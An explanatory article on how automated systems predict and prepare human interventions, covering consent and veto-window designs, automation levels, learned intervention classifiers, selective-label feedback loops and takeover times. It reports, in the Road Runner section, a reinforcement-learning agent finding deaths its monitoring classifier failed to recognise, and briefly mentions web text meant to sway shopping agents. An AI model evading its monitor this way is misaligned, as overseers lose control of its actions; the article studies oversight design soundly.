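# Pre-staged human overrides: who decides when a model predicts and prepares the intervention

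## What a pre-staged override is

A pre-staged override is an intervention in an automated process that a model predicts, selects and prepares before the human overseer acts. The overseer is the person formally entitled to approve, cancel or make the intervention, such as a finance manager or a pilot. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Ordinarily, the same person notices a problem, decides what to do and does it. In a pre-staged override, software detects the problem and does most of the choosing. The person receives a fully prepared action, or only learns that it has already been taken.

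The overseer does not have to be a specialist. AI agents now commonly ask users for approval while carrying out tasks for them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it.

### One payment, three versions

In a hypothetical company, an AI agent handles several hundred payments a day, overseen by a finance manager. The agent queues €40,000 for a regular supplier whose bank details changed the night before. Within 200 milliseconds, a second model monitoring the queue predicts that the manager would stop this payment, and it prepares the stop. What happens next depends on how the company has set up the system.

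- **Version A.** The stop waits for the manager's approval. Without approval, the payment goes out on schedule.
- **Version B.** The stop takes effect after three seconds unless the manager cancels it.
- **Version C.** The stop takes effect at once, and the manager receives a report.

Version A is management by consent, where the prepared action waits until the overseer approves it. Version B is management by exception, where the prepared action goes ahead unless the overseer cancels it. The decision window runs from when the overseer is alerted until the outcome can no longer be changed. If the outcome is whether the stop takes effect, the window lasts three seconds in B and does not exist in C, where the manager can only release the payment afterwards.

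The default on silence is what the system does if the overseer does nothing before the window closes. A manager who is on the phone all morning and never responds pays €40,000 in version A and nothing in version B, although the forecast is the same in both.

Small design choices can change what happens by default, even when the manager sees the same screen. If the company holds the payment while the manager decides, the prepared stop is already in force and approval only confirms it. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes HiSentinel, a model that supervises coding agents. One of its interventions suspends the agent, asks a human a question and keeps the agent suspended until the human answers, indefinitely if no answer comes. In version A, by contrast, the payment goes ahead on schedule if the manager doesn't respond.

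The consent and exception labels are also used in aviation. Olson and Sarter, in *Automation Management Strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low stakes moved their preference toward exception. But a pilot short of time and attention is also badly placed to catch a wrong action before it goes ahead. These questionnaire answers show what pilots want more than what they do. Still, 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them at some point, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both.

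### The loop and the levels

Most writing on oversight describes the human's position relative to a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. Version A puts the manager in the loop, and version B puts the manager on the loop. Version C comes closest to putting the manager over the loop, provided the manager reads the reports and adjusts the forecaster. A company could also choose the version according to the stakes, requiring approval for large payments and allowing a veto window for small ones.

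The vocabulary is not fully settled. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same supervisory role, in which a human can take control. When Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank had aligned its anti-money-laundering model with that framework and taken the over-the-loop approach, readers could not tell from the label alone whether staff had a chance to stop individual decisions or looked at totals later. The difference matters more as practice shifts. The interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that in the loop is today's default, and widely expected on the loop to follow, which in the payments example is a move from A to B. One interviewee described building confidence in the energy industry until "we can incrementally release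 the human".

An older scale draws finer distinctions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people operate underwater vehicles and manipulators from a distance, and they described ten ways of dividing a decision between operator and computer. Later authors condensed the list to roughly this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
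| 1 | Offers no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 (version A) | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 (version B) | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 (version C) | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides |
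| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The condensed wording of level 6 gives the human a "restricted time to veto". In the earlier, fuller wording, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Three seconds is a restricted time, but whether it is plenty depends on what the manager has to find out, so a system can satisfy the condensed wording while badly failing the earlier one.

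Johnson and colleagues also note that the scale was meant for "a single elemental decisive step", and the payments system takes several. The second model monitors the queue, interprets what it finds, picks a response and, depending on the version, carries it out. The three versions differ only in the last step. Version A rates in the middle of the scale for carrying out the stop and near the top for the earlier steps. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when one party filters the options and the other cannot know what else there was. The manager in version A can refuse any stop, but the system prompts a decision only on payments the forecaster picks out.

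Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, holds that authority passes to the machine at level 6, and that designs from there upward violate the principle that the human must remain the final authority. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which the manager in version B keeps the formal right to decide because they can still cancel. Inagaki doubts that the principle should always hold, and quotes the engineer William Rouse's objection that people most need an aid when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. Inagaki's example of level 6 is a ground-collision system for combat aircraft. The computer warns the pilot to pull up, leaves the aircraft alone if the pilot reacts aggressively, and takes over if the pilot does not respond, since the pilot may be unconscious and unable to consent.

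The veto window also has some quantitative support. Inagaki describes a simulation of an emergency procedure in a nuclear power plant that compared levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, while level 7 gave the best result for the operator's mental workload. The simulation used modelled operators, so it supports the case for speed but does not show how well real operators would use the veto.

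*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that levels 5 and 6 differ in kind, which the numbering doesn't show. An approval requirement is a gate because the process cannot produce its output without the human, whereas a veto window is a switch because the process runs by default and the human can redirect it. Baum and Laux would reserve "in the loop" for gates and "on the loop" for switches.

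The result of their test depends on which process it is applied to. In version A of the payments example, the manager is a gate for the stop, which cannot happen without approval, but a switch for the payment, which goes out by default. In version B, the manager is a switch for the stop and a gate for the flagged payment, which goes out only if someone cancels the stop. A company could therefore advertise a human in the loop in either version, and the claim would be true of either the stop or the payment. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined the title of their paper, *Humanwashing*, for this sort of use of the phrase, which presents a system in the best light and obscures what the person does.

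Under Baum and Laux's scheme, the manager in version C still has two kinds of influence. The manager can review reports, which can change how the system treats later payments, and set limits beforehand, which can shape what it does in the first place. Similarly, a driver who can't react faster than an emergency brake may still be able to adjust its sensitivity.

### Two forecasts

The second model predicts that the manager would stop the payment, which is different from predicting that the payment is fraudulent. If *x* is everything the model can observe about the payment, an intervention forecast estimates P(this overseer intervenes | *x*), and a harm forecast estimates P(harm | *x*).

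*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives a clear example of the intervention forecast. A person and a web-browsing agent share a task, and a model learns to predict at each step whether the person intervenes. A predicted intervention is correct if the person did intervene at that point, whether or not it was wise to do so. HiSentinel's target is closer to the harm forecast. It should intervene when there is good reason to expect that doing so will make the agent more likely to finish its task. Its training labels draw on what happened afterwards and on whether the agent could have recovered alone.

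The harm forecast and the intervention forecast can differ in either direction. Suppose the new bank details belong to a fraudster, but the manager is busy, has trusted this supplier for years, and would have let the payment through. An accurate harm forecast would lead to a stop, but an accurate intervention forecast would not. Or suppose the supplier really has changed banks, but the manager habitually stops every payment with new details until someone has telephoned. Then only the intervention forecast would lead to a stop. Improving the intervention forecast makes it match the overseer's decisions more closely, including those that come from bad habits.

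The two predictions also give the manager different reasons to agree. "This payment is probably fraudulent" is a claim about the world, which the manager can check against the invoice or by calling the supplier. "You would have stopped this payment" relies on the manager's own authority. If the manager then approves the stop, the approval may confirm the forecast or result from it.

### Stopping and starting

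The system will make mistakes whichever forecast it uses. It can let a dangerous action through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm). In the payments example, a false alarm usually means a supplier gets paid a day late.

A temporary stop does little harm because it is easy to undo. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, reserves the word "intervention" for such temporary changes, after which the automated process resumes. For example, a driver pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children walk past, then lets it continue. An emergency stop button, by contrast, ends the process. Even modest interventions can waste money, though. Herrmann notes that newly installed systems for predicting equipment failure often raise false alarms, and a plant that acted on all of them would pay for needless repairs.

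Other prepared actions cannot be undone. In 1983 the Soviet air-defence officer Stanislav Petrov received warnings of an incoming nuclear attack and correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Leins and Kaspersen, Carnegie Council, 2021) says Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, and contrasts this with automated systems that decide in milliseconds. In version B, with a retaliatory strike as the prepared action, the same alarm would have led to a launch if the officer had hesitated.

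The probability needed to justify an intervention varies widely between cases. Let *p* be the probability that an intervention is warranted, *M* the loss from failing to make it when it is, and *F* the loss from making it when it is not. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F* and holding back has an expected loss of *pM*, so acting is better when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a fraudulent payment loses €40,000 and a mistaken stop costs €100 in late fees and apologies, the threshold is about a quarter of one percent, so it makes sense to stop the payment on faint suspicion. If a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 91%. Because *p* comes from a forecast of harm, a company cannot replace it with the probability that its manager would intervene.

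Halting can itself cause harm. Delaying wages on payday, or a payment that keeps an insurance policy in force, may do damage that a later transfer can't repair. PDPC lists the reversibility of harm, along with its probability and severity, among the factors that should determine how much human involvement a system needs.

### Whose judgement

In versions A and B the manager has formal authority over the stop, but the records show very little about how the manager used it. Version A has one entry for the proposed stop and another for the approval. The manager may have opened the invoice, seen the unfamiliar account number and agreed, or may have pressed the button just because it was there. The second case would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite available evidence to the contrary. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight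 Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux, holds that a gate passed as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

Version B records even less: a proposed stop, no cancellation, and a completed stop. The entry is the same whether the manager spent the three seconds checking or was in the lift. Baum and Laux accept that where the system does not require an endorsement, watching and choosing not to intervene makes no causal difference to the result. They add that watching still serves a purpose, because an attentive overseer would have prevented a defective result. But the record of this stop does not show whether the manager would have cancelled a mistaken one.

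Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. Such arrangements fail the standard usually called "meaningful human control", which requires the human's part in a decision to be substantive, though its exact content is disputed. The manager in the example may have had every right to refuse the stop, and may even have agreed with it, but we would still need evidence that the manager's judgement settled the outcome.

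## How a model learns to predict a human's intervention

To predict that the finance manager would stop a payment, a model needs examples of payments the manager stopped and many the manager let through. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked out the basic method in *Trial without Error*. A human intervenes for a while, a classifier learns to imitate the interventions, and the classifier then takes over. They were working on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. Such an agent usually finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it. A human can block disastrous actions in advance, but nobody can watch an agent for the 100 million steps its training may take.

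### Four and a half hours of blocking

Saunders and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, with two of the researchers acting as overseers. The procedure went as follows:

1. For 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic move, the human blocked it, the game received a safe move instead, and the agent received a penalty. The system stored each screen and proposed move, with a label recording whether the human had blocked it.
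2. The researchers paused the game and trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", to reproduce the labels. The Blocker gives every proposed move a score and blocks any move that scores above a threshold. A low threshold lets fewer catastrophes through but stops more harmless moves. The researchers set it to avoid misses and put up with the extra false alarms.
3. The human left. The Blocker took over, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

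The Blocker resembles version C of the payments system, except that nobody receives a report.

The researchers chose an event in each Atari game to stand in for a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When the human, and then the Blocker, oversaw the agents, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

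Penalties alone did much worse. A comparison agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked its moves, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. The researchers attributed this to forgetting in Pong, because an agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalty that taught it to. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

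### Why the classifier failed in Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by losing a life at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of losing a life on purpose, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to catch it. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

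Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because that corner looked unlike anything in its training images. This is distribution shift, in which a classifier faces situations that differ from those it was trained on. Some shift is inevitable because an agent reaches new places as it improves. The problem was worse in Road Runner because the agent got more reward whenever it found a death that the Blocker did not recognise, so its random exploration became a search for the Blocker's mistakes. A fraudster does the same deliberately by varying the size and timing of transfers until one gets through.

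Labeling mistakes also contributed to the deaths. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the labels on the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

A blocker can score well on a test and still fail in this way. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained a similar blocker for an agent that had to cross a small island without entering the water. After 1,000 steps of human supervision, the blocker caught every unsafe move in a held-out test, and 81% of its alarms were correct. In the full training run, the agent still entered the water 22 times, compared with 100 times without a blocker. A test drawn from the supervised period is weak evidence of how a blocker will perform in places the agent reaches later.

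### Slow games, late rescues and the price of examples

Saunders and colleagues say the method requires an environment that moves slowly enough for a human to intervene while the examples are being collected. This rules out tasks that are inherently fast. Other tasks can be slowed down, but that may make the agent's learning impractically slow.

The harm must also be "locally avoidable", meaning that a correction just before it happens is enough. In Pong, the paddle can move up at the last moment, but a lost point often results from an error made hundreds of frames earlier. The researchers used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so their overseers needed no skill at the games. In the payments example, stopping a transfer to a fraudster's account at the last moment prevents the harm. But if the company signed a ruinous contract with the supplier months ago, stopping the payment won't undo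 it.

Human labour limits the method too. The time a person must spend watching is

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*,

where *t* is the time needed to judge one observation, *ρ* is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. The novice agent kept *ρ* low by attempting catastrophes often. Had the agent already learned to avoid them, *ρ* would have been around 100,000, and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect. A system that rarely goes wrong is expensive to learn oversight from.

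Having the machine ask for help can save labour. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, distinguish human-gated learning, in which a person watches throughout and decides when to step in, from robot-gated learning, in which the person does nothing until the robot asks. Their method begins with a human-gated period, then trains a score to be high where the robot's action differs from the person's by more than a set tolerance and low where the two agree. The robot asks for help when the score passes a threshold, so it asks less often as it comes to act like the person.

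In a driving simulator, this score tracked a person's interventions better than the usual measure, the robot's uncertainty about its own action. The uncertainty measure didn't trigger a request for help when a car ahead turned suddenly, but it did on a curve the robot could already handle. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in human takeover cost and learning efficiency over an uncertainty-based method. But an expert who no longer has to watch the robot will miss the mistakes it makes without requesting help.

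### From Atari to the browser

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* applies the idea to ordinary tasks such as finding a flight or buying a jumper. Twenty people each used a browser agent for 20 tasks, half of them standard and half of their own choosing. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 task records with more than 4,200 human and agent actions.

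A model trained on these records estimates, at each step *t*,

*p*(*yₜ* = 1 | *oₜ*, *âₜ*, *τₜ₋₁*).

The model estimates whether the person will intervene (*yₜ* = 1) or not (*yₜ* = 0). It bases this estimate on the current screen as an image and a text outline (*oₜ*), the action the agent proposes (*âₜ*), and everything the person and the agent have done so far (*τₜ₋₁*). It then outputs either "ask the user" or "continue".

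The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how often they intervened, how much they did themselves, how late they stepped in and whether they handed control back. They left the "hands-off" group out of training and testing because its records contained no interventions to predict. That is reasonable for measuring prediction, but it limits what the forecast can do. A model fitted to hands-off users would learn never to prompt them, whether their agents made no mistakes or the users weren't looking.

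The remaining data had about one intervention for every seven other steps, and this imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure of success. At that ratio, 800 steps would include 100 interventions. Suppose a model catches 80% of the interventions and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 700 steps. It misses 20 interventions and makes 70 needless prompts. The table compares this hypothetical model with two others.

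| Invented model | Interventions missed | Needless prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "continue" | 100 | 0 | 87.5% |
| Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms | 20 | 70 | 88.75% |
| Catches 95%, with 30% false alarms | 5 | 210 | 73.1% |

A model that never prompts anyone is right on 700 of 800 steps, which gives it 87.5% accuracy, but it provides no oversight. The model that catches 80 interventions is barely more accurate. The model that misses the fewest interventions has the lowest accuracy of the three, but it would be the best choice if a miss did a hundred times as much harm as a prompt.

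The real results have the same pattern. The test set held 251 steps, 37 of them interventions. The best of the specially trained models caught 8 of the 37 and raised 8 false alarms. Because the false alarms cancelled out the catches, its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as a model that always predicts "continue". The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is in percentage points, compared with the same models before training. One of those untrained models had prompted at nearly every step and scored 23.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two worked examples and allowed to reason, caught 21 of the 37 without special training but raised 74 false alarms. The trained model narrowly beat the next best, 0.303 to 0.293, on a score that rewards a prompt at exactly the right step and penalises early ones.

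The researchers then built the forecast into a working browser extension, PlowPilot, which prompts the user only where it predicts an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for the earlier agent. The underlying agent was the same, which suggests that the prompting made the difference, but 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier version, so the comparison is largely between different people. The ratings also covered effort, control, speed and fit with preferences, and they don't measure how many unwanted actions went through. On the test set, the general model behind the deployed versions caught 8 of 37 interventions. Users may well have liked being prompted less, including at some steps where they would have wanted to intervene.

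### Moving the threshold

A company that dislikes its mix of errors does not always need a new model. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, describe a model that runs an agent's action, asks the user about it or refuses it. Once the model has set aside the actions it refuses, it compares the probabilities it gives to running and asking. It runs the action if

*p*(run) / (*p*(run) + *p*(ask)) ≥ *τ*,

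and asks otherwise. Raising *τ* produces more questions. The same model can then serve a hospital records system, where almost every change needs confirmation, and a personal notepad, where few do.

Chen and colleagues measure two kinds of error separately. The over-ask rate is the share of actions the model should have run but asked about, and the under-ask rate is the share it should have asked about but ran. Reporting both rates shows when a model keeps one low by letting the other rise. DeepSeek-V3, an off-the-shelf model, had an over-ask rate of 3.7% and an under-ask rate above 57%. The same trade-off applies to approval classifiers in coding agents.

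Two language models produced the right answers for this test, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. These answers reflect what a careful reviewer thinks a user should be asked about, which may differ from what a given user would have stopped.

Another option is to let the model predict only when it is confident. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI agent could share with which tools, and trained a model to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time. Participants had allowed about 69% of the requests, so a model that always allowed sharing would have scored 69%. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, the trained model scored only 66.9%. It also granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When the researchers kept only its most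 confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those covered about a quarter of the requests, and the user would still have to be asked about the rest.

### Planning a correction before making it

The models described so far choose between letting an action through and calling a person. Veer, a system published in September 2026, prepares a whole correction. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built it to protect browser agents from deceptive websites, and describe it in *BEFORE ACTING, CHANGE THE STATE*. In their leading example, a shopping agent is about to check out, but the site has quietly added a warranty to the basket. Checking out is the right next step for the task, but it would also buy something the user never asked for.

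Veer predicts the result of the click and compares it with the user's original instruction. If the instruction does not cover that result, Veer writes down what has to change, what the basket should look like afterwards and what must stay as it is. It then plans every click of the correction before making any, because trying out fixes on the live page would alter the basket. After each click, it checks that the page has changed as expected and makes a new plan if it has not. The shopping agent then resumes from the corrected page.

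In 88 test cases with one deceptive design each, the unprotected agent completed the task without a deceptive outcome 60.2% of the time, and Veer raised this to 85.2%. When the researchers replaced the correction with a block, the figure fell to 50.0%, worse than having no protection, because blocked agents often didn't finish the task. Planning ahead mattered less, since a version that corrected the page one reaction at a time still reached 80.7%. A deceptive outcome still occurred in 14.7% of cases with Veer running when a site combined several deceptive designs.

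Unlike PlowPilot, Veer predicts a consequence and checks whether the user authorised it, so it needs no record of past interventions. Text on a website can help it work out what the user's instruction refers to, but cannot add to what the instruction permits. This guards against pages written to persuade the agent to buy something. It also means the user's authority comes entirely from a sentence written before the task began.

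### Reasons the person has not had yet

People often leave things out of their instructions that they turn out to care about. Participants in the CowCorpus study reported asking the agent to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and intervening to specify one only after they saw it going against their preference. The instruction didn't contain the reason for the intervention, and if this was a first purchase, no earlier intervention did either.

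In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's output. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but grading changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift, and some went back to revise earlier grades. The study was small and did not concern interventions, but if overseers work the same way, a model trained on their past decisions learns standards they would since have revised. They would have revised those standards partly by looking at new cases, which the model is meant to spare them from doing.

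Learning methods often depend on the human's corrections being right. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) trains an agent on a person's corrections and acknowledges assuming that the person always knows the best correction and demonstrates it accurately.

Suppose the finance manager reads that a supplier's owner has been charged with bribery. The manager would stop that day's payment to the supplier, but has never stopped one for this reason. A model might still predict the stop, from general knowledge or because the payment resembles others the manager stopped. But it would be guessing how the manager's reasons apply to a new kind of case, with limited support from past decisions. Wu and colleagues' data include a person who was generally willing to share information about travel, health and the smart home but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social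 life. The study's model predicted this person's choices with 49.0% accuracy, apparently because it applied habits from one group of subjects to the other. Even when a model guesses correctly, it remains a separate question whether the guess counts as the manager's own choice.

A model that imitates human interventions also learns only from the problems people notice. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), participants supervising a robot stepped in mainly when it stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had already explored. A model trained on such interventions will learn those signs, which are absent when a robot moves smoothly and steadily in the wrong direction.

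### The misses nobody records

The most serious problem begins when the model's predictions determine which steps the user is asked to review. In the earlier example of 800 steps, the model that catches 80% of interventions prompts the user 150 times. The user intervenes 80 times and lets the other 70 steps proceed. The log records no intervention on the remaining 650 steps, although the user would have intervened on 20 of them. Because nothing in the log distinguishes those 20 steps from the rest, the model's catch rate calculated from the log is 100% instead of 80%.

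If the company retrains the model on that log, it teaches the model that those 20 steps were fine. The apparent rate of intervention drops from 12.5% to 10%. Suppose, for simplicity, that each new model catches 80% of the kinds of intervention marked in its training data. The log will then contain 64 of the next 100 interventions the user would want to make, and about 51 of the 100 after that. The agent will appear to need less and less supervision. A user who kept watching could still step in unprompted and add the missed cases to the log, but the prompts are meant to let the user stop watching.

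Statisticians know a version of this as the problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits its formulation in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and notes that Begg and Greenes described a medical counterpart in 1983. If doctors learn the true diagnosis only for patients they choose to test, they can badly misjudge how accurately they diagnose.

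In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining can lead to the worst possible model, using a toy model with a single adjustable number. The model always rejects nine-tenths of the cases, so their outcomes are never observed. Retraining on the accepted tenth pushes the number to the top of its range, while retraining on all the cases would have pushed it to the bottom. The population never changes, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes. In lending, their main application, the outcome of a rejected loan request is at least visibly missing. An oversight log is worse if it records "no intervention" for a step that nobody looked at, because that entry looks the same as a decision not to intervene.

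The two kinds of forecast leave different errors undetected. If a fraud model lets a bad payment through, the fraud usually comes to light, but nobody checks whether a blocked payment was honest. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes how such false alarms enter later training data as confirmed fraud. With an intervention forecast, false alarms show up when the user approves the prompt without intervening, while misses go undetected.

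Acting on a harm forecast can also make a correct warning look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the drop never comes, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse the effects of repeatedly refitting a model to such data in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. The first model estimates the risk to patients, but its replacement estimates the risk to patients whose doctors have seen the first model's score. That risk is lower wherever the doctors acted, so if the replacement is used instead of the first model, doctors relax about patients who were safe only because of treatment. Depending on how strongly people respond to the score, repeated updates can settle on a score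 that accounts for its own effect or swing between two values indefinitely.

Liley and colleagues discuss several remedies, including a hold-out set, a group of cases in which the score plays no part. For harm forecasts this can be harmful, because some payments that the model would have stopped go through. The company can look for hidden misses with less risk by prompting the user at random on some of the steps where the model predicts "continue". Prompting on a random tenth of the 650 silent steps would add 65 prompts and, on average, reveal 2 of the 20 misses. The other 63 prompts would be needless, nearly doubling the 70 needless prompts the user already receives. The user would also have to consider each prompt properly, because if they approve a step out of habit when they would otherwise have intervened, the miss is recorded as a correct prediction.

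## How much time a person needs, and how much the system leaves

Prompting a user helps only if the user has time to think about the prompt. Reaction time is a poor guide to how much time that is. It measures how quickly someone gives a response they have already chosen to a signal they are expecting, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. An overseer who receives a prepared action has more to do. They must notice the alert, work out what it is about, judge whether the action is right, and respond. If *W* is the decision window and

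*T* = *t*(perceive) + *t*(understand) + *t*(judge) + *t*(act),

then a veto can carry the overseer's judgement only if *T* < *W*. The stages can overlap a little, so the sum somewhat overstates the time needed. Meeting the condition does not prove that the overseer judged anything, but if the window is too short, they cannot have formed a judgement within it.

### Three seconds for a payment

In version B of the payments example, the prepared stop takes effect after three seconds unless the manager cancels it. The table gives invented but plausible times for checking whether the stop is right.

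| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 1 s |
| Read the supplier's name, the amount and the reason for the stop | 6 s |
| Open the invoice and compare the account numbers | 40 s |
| Decide | 3 s |
| Press "cancel" | 1 s |

The manager needs 51 seconds but has only three. Noticing the alert and pressing the button take two of those three seconds. Calling the supplier is the check most likely to resolve the question, but it would take several minutes.

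A three-second veto can still be useful. If the supplier mentioned its new bank to the manager yesterday, the manager can recognise the name and cancel the hold, because they have already made the judgement. But three seconds is too short to find anything out. The manager can still release the payment later, so their control over it depends less on the veto than on whether they go back and look at what the system stopped.

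### Drivers taking back control

Some of the best measurements of these times come from research on automated cars. The car drives itself until it detects an obstacle it cannot handle, then alerts the driver, who may be reading or playing a game. The "time budget" is the time between the alert and the moment the car would reach the obstacle.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from the alert, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

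Much of this spread reflects how much time the drivers had. In one experiment, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. In another, drivers with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds to take over. In studies that compared long and short time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had the long one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and settle into position. A short takeover time may therefore just mean that the driver had to hurry.

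Drivers also responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages probably understate how long a driver needs when the car interrupts them only once in several months. A finance manager who rarely sees an alert may also need more time than repeated tests would suggest.

Takeover time does not measure whether the driver responded correctly. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, because crashes come more from unusually slow responses than from average ones.

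Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, came closer to measuring understanding. Situation awareness means knowing what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Thirty-four people each watched 24 animated clips showing the view from a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, the viewer placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster, slower or at the same speed.

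Viewers could tell which lane the cars were in after about 3 seconds. They stopped getting measurably better at counting the cars after about 7 seconds, and at locating them after about 12. Their judgement of the cars' relative speeds was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, because they had to find the cars before they could track them. A driver needs those speeds to predict whether changing lanes will end in a collision.

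The viewers' sense of whether they had enough time did not correlate significantly with how well they did. If an overseer says a window was long enough, that is therefore weak evidence that it was.

Simulator experiments reviewed by Lu and colleagues show that drivers can be ready to steer before they know what is beside them. In a study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers looked up about 0.5 seconds after the alert, had their hands on the wheel at 1.5 seconds, and checked their mirrors at about 3 seconds. Mok and colleagues (2015) found that few drivers got through a hazard safely with 2 seconds' notice, while those with 5 or 8 seconds drove considerably more safely.

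Subtler dangers take longer to spot. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) handed control back to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard and compared them with drivers who had been in control all along. The drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as the others. Other simulator research suggests that a driver's control of the car can take 20 to 40 seconds to settle completely.

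### A five-second minimum for weapons

In *Hands on the Trigger*, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) applies this research to weapons. The group wants Congress to require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

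A shorter article from the group, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, gives examples of exempt systems. Trophy and Iron Fist protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles within milliseconds, and other systems shoot down artillery and mortar shells. The minimum would apply to less urgent attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships, and the armed services could require more time.

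The group relies mainly on driving research, including the experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter. It interprets this research as showing that people need at least about three seconds to form even minimal situation awareness, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that more time brings diminishing returns. Five seconds is in the middle of that range.

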